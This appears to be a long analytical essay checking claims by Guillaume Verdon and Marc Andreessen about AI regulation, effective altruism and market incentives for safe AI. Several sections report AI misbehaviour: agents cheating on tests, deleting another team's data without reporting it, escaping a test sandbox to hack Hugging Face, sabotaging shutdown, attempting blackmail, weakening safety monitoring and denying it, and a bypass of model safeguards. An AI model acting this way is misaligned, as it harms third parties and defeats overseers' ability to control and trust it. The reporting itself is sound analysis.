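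The threshold for models was also far beyond the reach of hobbyists. Even 100,000 of these chips running constantly at full theoretical speed would need nearly 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, according to outside estimates.

The order also did not put open models under government control. It said that publishing a model's weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation" but also lets people remove the safeguards. It told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days. In its July 2024 report, the department recommended monitoring the risks and did not call for restrictions.

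Verdon described possible extensions of the rule as if they were already law and applied to "everybody". He could fairly have said that a limited rule might expand. Officials had the power to change the thresholds, and the consultation was to consider regulation as well as voluntary measures. More companies would also have crossed a fixed threshold as chips improved; Elon Musk's xAI built a cluster of about 100,000 H100s within a year of the interview. A developer planning to publish a very large model might also have found it odd to report on how it was protecting the weights.

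President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). His own order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government early access to powerful models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order expressly rules out its use to create mandatory licences for developing or releasing AI models. Three years after Verdon warned of a registration system, none had been introduced, largely because the presidency had changed hands.

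### OpenAI's board and the "global panopticon"

Verdon said that effective altruists "influence most AI orgs now" and were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI". When he recorded the interview, in about the second week of December 2023, the board had three voting members, none of whom was known as an effective altruist. They were former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo.

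The claim would have been more reasonable a month earlier, when two of OpenAI's six directors had clear links to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations. They had considerable influence over OpenAI, but needed other directors' votes to use it. They were two of the four directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November, and both left the board when he returned a few days later, before Verdon spoke.

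He knew about these events, because two hours earlier he had told Fridman that OpenAI "almost got dismantled a couple of weeks ago" and had blamed an ideology of slowing AI down. The directors officially said they removed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with them. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, had caused the removal. Verdon could not have known that finding in December, but he had no good evidence for his own explanation.

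He was more cautious about Anthropic, where he thought effective altruists would have "some control". This was a reasonable guess, because Anthropic had announced a trust with the power to choose a growing share of its directors, and one of the first trustees ran the American branch of Effective Ventures.

The claim about a "global panopticon" almost certainly refers to Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Bayeslord had also paraphrased loosely in the Twitter Space with Andreessen. A panopticon is a prison designed so that a guard can watch every inmate. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He imagines that scientists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from ordinary materials. Among billions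 of people, a few would probably use one, and punishing them afterwards would be too late.

Bostrom thinks a world in this position would need either to keep dangerous technology from spreading or to become extremely good at stopping people before they act. He illustrates the second option with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers look for signs that somebody is building a weapon. He also warns that surveillance on this scale could strengthen despots.

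Verdon was right that a leading figure in AI safety, Bostrom, had described such a system and taken it seriously. But Bostrom's argument depends on humanity having drawn a black ball or having strong reason to expect one, and Verdon's word "proposed" leaves out that condition. Verdon also attributed the idea to "proponents of AI safety" in general, though none of the four recommendations Fridman had read out earlier involved watching the public.

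### Will the market select for aligned AI?

Verdon's most important prediction was that companies will sell safe AI because customers demand it. He favours a liability rule that makes customers pay for accidents. He expected those customers to avoid unreliable products, so developers of reliable ones would win more business and the others would have to improve or fail. By "aligned" he meant that AIs "do what you want them to do".

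Ordinary products often do get safer like this, but the argument relies on several conditions:

- The law has to make somebody pay for the harm, and they have to be able to afford it.
- Buyers have to be able to tell which systems are safe before something goes wrong.
- The harm has to fall on the buyer, or on someone the buyer must compensate.
- Buyers have to care more about safety than about whatever they would give up to get it.

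Zvi Mowshowitz's August 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz, *Pick Your Poison* on The Cognitive Revolution, provides evidence on the last condition. Mowshowitz chose two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. He called GPT-4o an "absurd sycophant" because it flattered its users, and o3 a "lying liar" because it often told them things that weren't true. He argued that people kept using o3 because it was much better at reasoning than its rivals. He used it himself, though he switched to other models for easier tasks and looked for reasons to stop using it.

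The case of GPT-4o supports both sides. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days after users complained about flattery, as Verdon would predict. But when the company replaced the model that August, so many people protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers. A year later, Mowshowitz and Labenz were still seeing demands for its return under Altman's posts. A market cannot correct a fault that many customers enjoy. On Verdon's definition, a model that gives users the praise they want is aligned, but critics called GPT-4o misaligned because they thought it was bad for those users.

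Mowshowitz accepted that safety has some market value. He agreed that customers want reliability and said this was one reason Anthropic had done so well, but he argued that they want capability even more. He also said that he now trusts a factual statement from a leading model more than one from a typical human eyewitness, and that readers had caught only a handful of AI errors in his posts over several years. Developers have clearly become better at fixing faults that customers notice and dislike.

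Labenz described a more optimistic view, which he attributed to David Dalrymple, a safety researcher known as Davidad. Dalrymple had reportedly lowered his p(doom) from about 70 percent to less than 5 percent. He thinks that training models on a written statement of values makes them behave well, that training them heavily on automatically scored tasks makes them behave badly, and that customers' complaints will push developers towards the first method. This is a more detailed version of Verdon's argument.

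Mowshowitz replied that the better method still fails too often, and that a company in a race may not use it if the other method produces more capable models. He added that even perfectly obedient AIs could compete with one another for resources until people no longer had any power. Verdon would probably answer that competition keeps any single AI in check, but Mowshowitz was worried about humans who cannot compete at all, and a balance among AIs would not protect them.

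In December 2026, the start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that gives buyers better information. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports further results in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

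| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These results partly support Verdon. He had predicted that auditing firms "would naturally pop up", and Gray Swan is a private company that tests other companies' models. Buyers who want an honest agent can now find one, and two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, took the seven best places.

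But the figures do not show that customer demand caused the low rates, since both companies also do a lot of safety research for other reasons. They do show that developers were willing to release models that cheat in more than half of test runs. Google's two results differ so much that the company was evidently able to build a model with a far lower rate. InternetUA also reported that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. This is a problem for Verdon, who relies on open models to prevent a few companies from dominating AI.

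Even the best developers' models sometimes cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined tried to get round the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute points out that a model that cheats can appear to have an ability it lacks. Buyers who rely on test scores may therefore reward cheating.

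Harm to outsiders is the hardest problem for Verdon's theory. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it, so the person who gave the instruction got the space they wanted while the other team lost its work. Inside a company, a manager might eventually notice and complain, but a stranger harmed on the other side of the world has less influence over which AI the company buys next.

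Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped from the controlled environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. The market had no chance to reject the OpenAI model responsible, because it did the damage during testing, before anyone could buy it.

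Liability could still give a developer a reason to prevent such an attack, and Verdon and Mowshowitz partly agree on this. Mowshowitz opposes laws that prescribe how companies must train their models, because governments are slow to correct a bad rule. He would rather hold developers strictly liable, without proof of negligence, when an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally. OpenAI built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it would be responsible under his rule and probably under Verdon's too. But somebody would have to write and enforce a liability law before the market could respond to it.

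## Marc Andreessen's account of Biden officials' AI plans, 2024 to 2025

In late 2024 Marc Andreessen began telling podcast audiences that officials in President Biden's administration had privately told him they would let only two or three companies develop AI, under the government's control, and that start-ups were pointless. Nobody could look this up, whereas Fridman could have checked several of Verdon's claims in a public document. In 2023 Andreessen had predicted that large AI companies would seek regulatory capture, and now he was describing a government that wanted to give it to them. He told the story to at least three hosts in less than eight weeks.

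### Joe Rogan

Joe Rogan released his interview with Marc Andreessen on 26 November 2024, three weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) had reported in July that Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, were backing Trump.

About two and a half hours into the episode, Andreessen said the Biden administration had tried to destroy the cryptocurrency industry and was about to do the same to AI. When Rogan asked why and how, Andreessen replied that officials wanted a few large companies they could control, and that those companies would accept control in return for rules too expensive for any start-up to follow. He gave banking as a precedent, as he had in his 2023 essay, this time saying that the number of new American banks had "dropped to 0" since the 2010 reform. New banks did become rare, but regulators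 approved about a dozen in some later years, and low interest rates had also made banking less profitable.

Rogan then asked which agency was responsible. Andreessen listed several, mostly in connection with cryptocurrency and drones. The only one he tied to AI was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects bank customers and borrowers.

Andreessen made the claim about the meetings eight minutes later, at 2:45 in Speak AI's *#2234*, a machine transcript of the episode. He said he had been in "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in" that spring, and that officials were taking his group "through their plans". When Rogan asked whether he could talk about it, Andreessen said the plan was complete government control. He said officials had told him not to start start-ups, because they would not let them succeed, and had described the matter as already finished. The machine transcript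 mixes up the speakers here, but Inside Analysis transcribed the same exchange with the speakers named, and the wording closely matches.

Rogan said "Oh my God" and asked what a person does after a meeting like that. "You endorse Donald Trump," Andreessen replied. Rogan then asked whether Andreessen's old friends still invited him to parties. Two minutes later, Rogan said it helped to hear such things from somebody well informed, and called what the administration was trying to do with AI terrifying.

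This barely earns a 1 on the challenge scale, because Rogan asked his only question about the content of the meetings before he had heard the claim. He vouched for the claim once he heard it, and he never asked who had spoken or who else was in the room. Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True* (2024) also describes it as unclear who said this and in what meeting, though its writer, a sympathetic listener, had seen a short clip and then watched the whole episode to learn more.

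### Bari Weiss

Andreessen repeated the claim in the second week of December on Honestly, the podcast of Free Press founder Bari Weiss. He now dated the meetings to May and called them "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, later quoted him as saying AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". He also said that when he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, officials replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again.

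Weiss's next question is unconfirmed because The Free Press sells the full episode to subscribers, and the free extract from *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* ends before the conversation reaches AI. Her response is therefore not graded.

The evidence on how Weiss approached Andreessen is mixed. The introduction previews an explanation of "how President Biden tried to kill tech and control AI", which presents Andreessen's version as fact. It also discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in The Free Press, and that he had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. But Weiss did ask him awkward questions. When Andreessen argued that every society is really an oligarchy, she asked whether he was a turncoat or had simply moved to a new oligarchy, and he said both.

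### Ross Douthat

In *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (Douthat, 2025), the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Andreessen for about an hour. The episode was released on 17 January, three days before Trump took office. Andreessen again said the administration had wanted to "kill" AI. Douthat objected before he had heard about the meetings. He asked what Andreessen meant, since Biden's officials would say they wanted America to lead the world in AI while keeping dangerous technology from its enemies, and he asked why that was wrong.

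Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduces the most detailed of the three accounts. Andreessen said he and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024. They couldn't see Biden, but they met "very senior people in the White House, in the inner core". These officials told them that the government would directly control two or three large AI companies, and that people would no longer be able to write code and release it on the internet. When the two investors asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, the officials replied that the government had classified some physics and would do the same for mathematics or AI if it needed to.

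Douthat's objection earns a 2. The grade covers only what he said before Andreessen described the meetings, because the published extract ends with that description. Still, by confronting Andreessen with the administration's own description of its policy, Douthat got him to give a month, mention a companion and indicate the officials' rough rank, details Andreessen hadn't given when Rogan reacted with astonishment.

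| | Rogan | Weiss | Douthat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 26 November 2024 | Second week of December 2024 | 17 January 2025 |
| Date of the meetings | "This spring" | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Who spoke for the government | "They" | Government officials | Very senior White House staff |
| Future of AI start-ups | Officials would not permit them to succeed | "Not going to be allowed to exist" | None |
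| Threat to classify mathematics | Not in this passage | Yes | Yes, if necessary |
| What the host asked about the claim | "Can you talk about it?" | Unconfirmed | Why the administration's own account of its policy was wrong |
| Grade | 1 | – | 2 |

The core of Andreessen's story is the same in all three versions, which counts in his favour. TechCrunch reported that he also described to Weiss a young staff who were "radicalized" and "out for blood". He may have been talking about different people from the senior officials he mentioned to Douthat. It matters which group talked about two or three companies, because a junior aide, unlike a chief of staff, cannot commit a White House to a policy.

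### What Andreessen's partner remembers

Ben Horowitz, who was at the meetings, gave his own account in February 2026, when the interviewer who publishes under the initials AWG asked him in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* whether officials had really talked about classifying AI. Horowitz said he had argued that AI is mathematics, so restricting AI models means outlawing some mathematics. By his account, an official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and said the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. Horowitz said he was shocked.

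Horowitz's account is the best support for Andreessen's because Horowitz was also in the room and describes a specific exchange. But it is not independent, since he shares the firm's interests, had endorsed the same candidate, and spoke more than a year after the story became famous. The official's remark is still easy to believe, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, unless the government chose to release it.

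Horowitz's version is also milder. In it, an official says that the government *can* classify mathematics, not that it plans to, and may have said so to win an argument with a visitor who had just said it was impossible. Andreessen's account to Douthat keeps some of this caution in the phrase "if we need to". Horowitz did not mention two or three companies or a ban on start-ups, but AWG had asked him only about classification, so his silence proves little. AWG did not ask for the official's name either.

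Other evidence supports the claim that the two men had access to the White House. In the podcast where they explained their support for Trump, months before the Rogan interview, they said they had met Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the passage. The passage is consistent with Andreessen's phrase "the inner core", but it does not show that either official made the remarks. Axios' *Startups and VCs step up their D.C. game* reported on 20 May 2024 that the firm was visiting more lawmakers' offices, so it was lobbying in Washington that month.

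Techdirt used the same podcast to argue that the founders cared most about access, because they spent so long complaining that Biden and some agency heads would not meet them. Andreessen's own account partly supports this reading. He has said that his political shift crystallised when Biden snubbed him at the White House, according to Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025). But in his telling, the snub and the alarming meetings happened on the same trip, so he could have been both offended and frightened.

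### Ben Buchanan's answer

Ezra Klein, another New York Times columnist, was the first prominent host to ask a former Biden official about Andreessen's claim. In March 2025 he interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once, and that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competition. He then pointed Klein to the administration's record, including the competition section of Biden's executive order on AI, guidance for government departments to buy AI from a range of suppliers, and the law that subsidised American chip factories.

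Buchanan did not accept Andreessen's description, but he didn't flatly deny that anybody had said those things. He could speak only for the meeting he attended, and it is unclear from the exchange whether that was one of the meetings Andreessen meant. His answer confirms that Andreessen discussed start-ups with a senior official responsible for AI.

Much of the public record supports Buchanan's account. In its readout of a January 2024 meeting on AI and competition, the White House (2024) said it was committed to promoting competition across the whole government, including through antitrust law. Officials from the National Security Council and the Justice Department attended. The executive order directed agencies to stop dominant companies from disadvantaging their rivals. Two months after the May meetings, the Commerce Department published a report on open models that did not call for restrictions.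 In its final week, the administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced models but exempted weights that developers had already published.

A government that intended to abolish AI start-ups would have had little reason to do any of this. Still, officials sometimes tell visitors things they would never publish, and Andreessen was describing plans for a second term that never happened. The public record makes it unlikely that his account describes settled policy, but it cannot rule out that officials said what he reports.

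Buchanan also said that the economics of AI was pushing the industry towards a few large companies, because each generation of models costs so much more to train, and that the administration had been pushing against this. His remark suggests how both men could be telling the truth as they saw it. An official might have told Andreessen that only two or three companies would be able to afford the most powerful models, that the government would have to work closely with them, and that start-ups had no chance of competing. Many people in the industry believed the same, but Andreessen had been warning about regulatory capture for a year and could easily have heard this as a threat.

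This explanation doesn't account for Andreessen's claim to Rogan that officials said they would not "permit" start-ups to succeed. People don't say that when making a forecast. Either an official did say it, or Andreessen remembered the conversation as more sinister than it was.

OpenAI's Sam Altman may also have disputed Andreessen's account. *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*, a report from the news aggregator All Global News, offers little to support its headline. It is not evidence for either side without a confirmed record of what Altman said or any sign that he attended the meetings.

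### What a host could still have asked

A guest's account of a private conversation is hard for a host to test during an interview. Only the people in the room heard what the officials told Andreessen, so a host could not look it up. Doubting such an account also seems like calling the guest a liar, which is more uncomfortable than disputing an argument. The guest may have a good reason not to name the officials.

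Andreessen could be honest and still misremember the conversation. He was speaking six to eight months afterwards, and people usually remember the gist of what somebody told them and reconstruct the words later. When he says "they told us", he may be combining remarks from several people in several meetings.

But a host can learn a good deal without disputing the guest's honesty. These questions would have helped most:

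- **Were those the official's words or a summary?** Andreessen switches between the two, often within a sentence.
- **Did the official describe a plan, a forecast or a legal power?** The answer would separate the alarming reading from the two milder ones.
- **Did "start-ups" mean every company using AI, or only those training the largest models?** Andreessen's firm invests in both kinds. A rule that affected only the largest models would have left most start-ups alone.
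- **What was the official's job?** A guest who will not give a name can often give a rank or a department.
- **Who else was there, and did anyone take notes?** An email that Andreessen or Horowitz sent that evening would be better evidence than anything either of them said after the election.
- **What did the firm do next?** In September 2024 it joined a $1 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence, a new AI company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. The partners may have expected Trump to win, or they may have taken the warning less literally than Andreessen later suggested.

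Rogan could have checked some of this by asking his producer to do a quick search. The founders' own podcast had already named Zients and Sullivan, so Rogan could also have asked whether either of them had said what Andreessen described. Five minutes before Andreessen described the meetings, Rogan had asked his producer to find a video of Chinese drones forming a dragon in the sky, and they watched it on air.

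The White House also published its visitor records. On 4 October 2024 it added 90,735 entries for June, bringing the total to about 1.65 million, according to its *June 2024 Visitor Logs Records Posted* (2024). Since it released the records month by month, those for May were probably already public. An entry could have shown when Andreessen visited and perhaps whom he went to see, but not what anyone said. A missing entry would have proved little, since the disclosure policy had exceptions and officials can meet people elsewhere.

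### How the claim spread

Soon after the Rogan interview, on 27 November, an account called Geiger Capital posted a clip of the exchange that ends with Andreessen endorsing Trump. The account likened the alleged plan to the methods of the Chinese Communist Party, a comparison that Rogan had introduced during the interview and Andreessen had taken up. The clip led Power Line's writer, who had never listened to Rogan before, to the episode.

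News outlets differed in how carefully they repeated the story. Inside Analysis wrote that the administration had told Andreessen "point blank" that it would allow only two or three companies. TechCrunch described what he "walked away believing", making clear that this was one participant's impression. UnHerd focused on another part of the Weiss interview, in which Andreessen warned that political control of AI could be a million times more dangerous than political control of social media, because AI would run schools, health care and government.

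In 2026 the claim came up again in a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. Anthropic had tried to limit how the administration used its AI in military operations, and on 27 February Trump attacked the company on social media. MRC Free Speech America reported in March that David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, had cited what Andreessen told Weiss and said that Anthropic had since hired the officials behind Biden's policy. But Andreessen had not told his audiences which officials told him to give up on start-ups, so although Sacks could show that Anthropic employed people who had worked for Biden, he could not show that those officials were among them.

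No confirmed evidence shows that the podcast claim changed government policy. The Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order in its July 2024 platform, before Andreessen told Rogan, Weiss or Douthat about the meetings. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than two months after the Rogan interview. Andreessen has since become a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. That role gives him a direct way to influence policy.

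Andreessen's story did not make Rogan a reliable opponent of AI regulation. In June 2025, Rogan was appalled to learn that a Republican budget bill would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. *Joe Rogan on AI safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, expresses surprise that Rogan did not connect the proposal with Andreessen, who had appeared on his show seven months earlier and celebrated Trump's victory as an escape from AI regulation. The post suggests, as a guess, that investors such as Andreessen were behind the provision.

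## Guillaume Verdon with Steve Hsu, July 2026

The physicist Steve Hsu interviewed Verdon at Manifest, a conference in Berkeley, California, and released the conversation in July 2026 as episode 115 of his podcast, Manifold. They must have spoken in mid-June, because Verdon mentions events from "this week" that happened then. John Greer and Lei Huang, Hsu's partners on the documentary *Machine God*, asked the questions at the end. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* gives the chapter times, and the full transcript shows how each questioner responded to Verdon's answers.

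### A host who wanted an optimist

Hsu complained at the start that the film had become "doomer-ish" because he had let his two colleagues overwhelm him with their pessimism. He welcomed Verdon as "some positive energy". When Verdon joked that he asks people who fear AI whether they have an anxiety disorder, Hsu replied, "Most of them do." Later Hsu said flatly that he did not want Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, running the world. He ended his part of the interview by saying, "Don't be a doomer."

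The film partly explains this. Manifold shows that Hsu had already interviewed safety researchers for it, including Jesse Hoogland. He therefore needed someone to argue the other side. He also shares much of Verdon's outlook. He founded a company that screens embryos' genes, and he said that if "some ape-like thing" is still in charge in the far future, something will have gone very badly wrong.

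### Does fearing a danger make it more likely?

Verdon's opening argument was about hyperstition. In Manifold's transcript it has three steps:

- The brain predicts the future, and people also steer the world towards what they predict.
- People who are obsessed with an AI catastrophe will therefore help to cause one.
- If they stopped thinking about it, it would be much less likely to happen.

Verdon takes the first step from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory of active inference treats perception and action as two ways to make predictions and sensations match. But in that theory, the predictions that guide action describe conditions a creature needs or prefers, such as a normal body temperature. Somebody who vividly imagines a house fire is more likely to buy a smoke alarm than to set the house on fire. Verdon's own example works the same way. He asked Hsu to imagine a water bottle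 on the edge of a table, where it might spill over the cameras, and said an anxious person would want to act to remove the uncertainty. The obvious action is to move the bottle, which makes a spill less likely.

Still, some dangers do behave as Verdon describes. A bank run can start with little more than depositors expecting one. Preparing for a danger can also create it, as in his lab-leak example, where people who worry about terrible viruses start exploring similar designs and then one escapes. Whether COVID-19 is an example is disputed, but in 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox that she had probably caught from a research laboratory in the same building.

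Smallpox is also the best counterexample. It killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and it stopped because health workers, who thought about it constantly, traced outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case was in 1977. Parker died the next year because of research on the disease, but far more people would have died if health workers had ignored it.

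Preparing for a danger is most likely to backfire when it involves building or spreading the dangerous thing, or when it frightens a rival into building it. It usually helps when the danger exists whether or not anyone worries about it, and when people can work on the defence without making the threat worse. AI safety work includes both kinds of preparation. A company that trains a model to attack computers so that it can study the attacks is taking the risk Verdon describes, but a researcher who checks whether a finished model lies to its testers is not. Verdon's advice to stop thinking about catastrophe would end both kinds of work.

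The best evidence for Verdon's view came from Greer, who mentioned that OpenAI's Sam Altman had given Yudkowsky some credit for the boom in AI. Verdon agreed that safety advocates had "spawned the current market cycle". He said that by describing human-level AI so vividly, they showed company leaders what to build and supplied clever recruits obsessed with it. This is plausible, and some safety advocates in Berkeley regret it. But it shows that predictions of very powerful AI attract money and talent, and optimists make those predictions too.

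Verdon did not mention a more literal version of this idea. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines turning on their makers, so a model might learn to play that part. Developers could test for this and change the training data, but they would have to think about the danger to do so.

Verdon also applies the argument selectively. When Hsu asked him for a nightmare scenario in which safety advocates get their way, he said he almost didn't want to think about it, in case it gave them ideas, but then described a world government that uses a single AI to manipulate the population into consenting to anything. He evidently believes describing this future will help people avoid it. In the same answer he imagined a cautious civilisation that convinces itself it need not think about asteroids, until one wipes it out. Safety advocates think this describes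 his own attitude to AI well.

### "Stateless machines"

Verdon thinks safety advocates wrongly picture AI systems as greedy, suspicious humans. He told Hsu that current models have "little to no interest in self-persistence" because they are "literally stateless machines". They start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, like the main character in the film *Memento*.

The technical part is mostly right. A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, and it knows about earlier work only if software supplies a record. But it can still pursue a goal. The man in *Memento* cannot form new memories, so he uses notes and tattoos to hunt down somebody he wants to kill. AI agents can likewise save a plan in a file and resume it later.

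Researchers had also tested how models respond to the prospect of being switched off. In May 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. That month Anthropic described tests in which Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, learned that an engineer was about to replace it and usually tried blackmail. Neither result proves that a model wants to survive, because Anthropic had deliberately left Claude few other options and o3 may have sabotaged the script only to finish its task.

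Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months before the interview, describes unstaged incidents. One early version posted internal technical material on a public web page, against the user's wishes. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one test job, it stopped all similar jobs, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions, according to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, but Anthropic did not think the final model was completely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

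These incidents are consistent with what Verdon said, since the models were carrying out users' requests badly rather than trying to preserve themselves. But they are less consistent with the reassurance he drew from it, because Bostrom argues that a system can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct.

OpenAI disclosed more after the interview. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, around the time Verdon spoke to Hsu. A few days later, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Verdon could not have known any of this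 in June, but an agent that weakens monitoring makes itself harder to stop, whatever its reason.

His claim also conflicts with his own theory. He told Hsu that complexity arises because every system tries to maximise its persistence, and told Greer that this is "just reality". If so, AI systems should try to persist too. He conceded that machines might want to persist if their makers gave them lasting memory, and that a movement to unplug them could then provoke a war. But that is a reason to study the question before anyone builds such machines. Hsu did not challenge him and moved on to humans merging with AI.

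### Did Anthropic bring its trouble on itself?

Verdon gave Anthropic as a current example of hyperstition. He said that "a certain company" had trained a large model for cyberattacks and that the "debacle" with the Trump administration had followed. He suggested that this might not have happened if the company had simply built a very intelligent model.

He was referring to the Mythos models and to Fable 5, a related model for general use. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that used flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview turned them into working attacks 181 times, whereas an earlier model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

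Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its programme for defenders, gives the same explanation. If it is correct, the very intelligent model Verdon would have preferred would also have been good at hacking.

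Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, and at least one outside researcher doubted it. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay that describes itself as highly speculative, suggests that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks. Cyberattacks suit training in which a model practises a task and software checks whether it succeeded. The essay points out that Mythos Preview improved far more at hacking than at most other things, whereas making a model bigger tends to improve everything modestly. It also suggests that Anthropic already had suitable exercises because it had been testing its models for dangerous abilities.

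That last suggestion is almost exactly what Verdon means by hyperstition, and it is the best support for his claim, but it is a guess. The essay adds that other developers and the open-source community could probably do the same within a year. If so, ignoring the danger would have left defenders less prepared, and the essay praises Anthropic for using the time to help them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise called the model a step up at a time when AI was already improving rapidly at hacking.

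Verdon also conflated two disputes with the government, one of which was over military contracts. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government then tried to declare the company a supply-chain risk, but a judge blocked it. That dispute had nothing to do with cyberattack training. Verdon told Hsu that Anthropic had "lost control of their own model" because the government used it for warfare. If he meant the raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* dates to January 2026, special forces used Claude before Anthropic's staff had access to even an early version of Mythos.

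The other dispute, which had just begun when Verdon spoke, did concern hacking. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company had to disable both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, somebody had used the technique to find a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without the technique.

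Verdon was right that the models' hacking ability led to the order, but the government was apparently worried about weak safeguards, not about why Anthropic had trained the model as it did. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a settled procedure to replace case-by-case decisions.

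Verdon instead concluded that Anthropic had concentrated too much power in one model. He did not criticise the order. In 2023 he had called for a "separation of AI and state", but he told Hsu that he was "aligned with the current admin" and thought its AI policy had been good so far. The order applied to any foreign national, including Verdon, a Canadian who was still working towards American citizenship. Hsu could have asked whether Verdon would have criticised it if a Democratic president had issued it.

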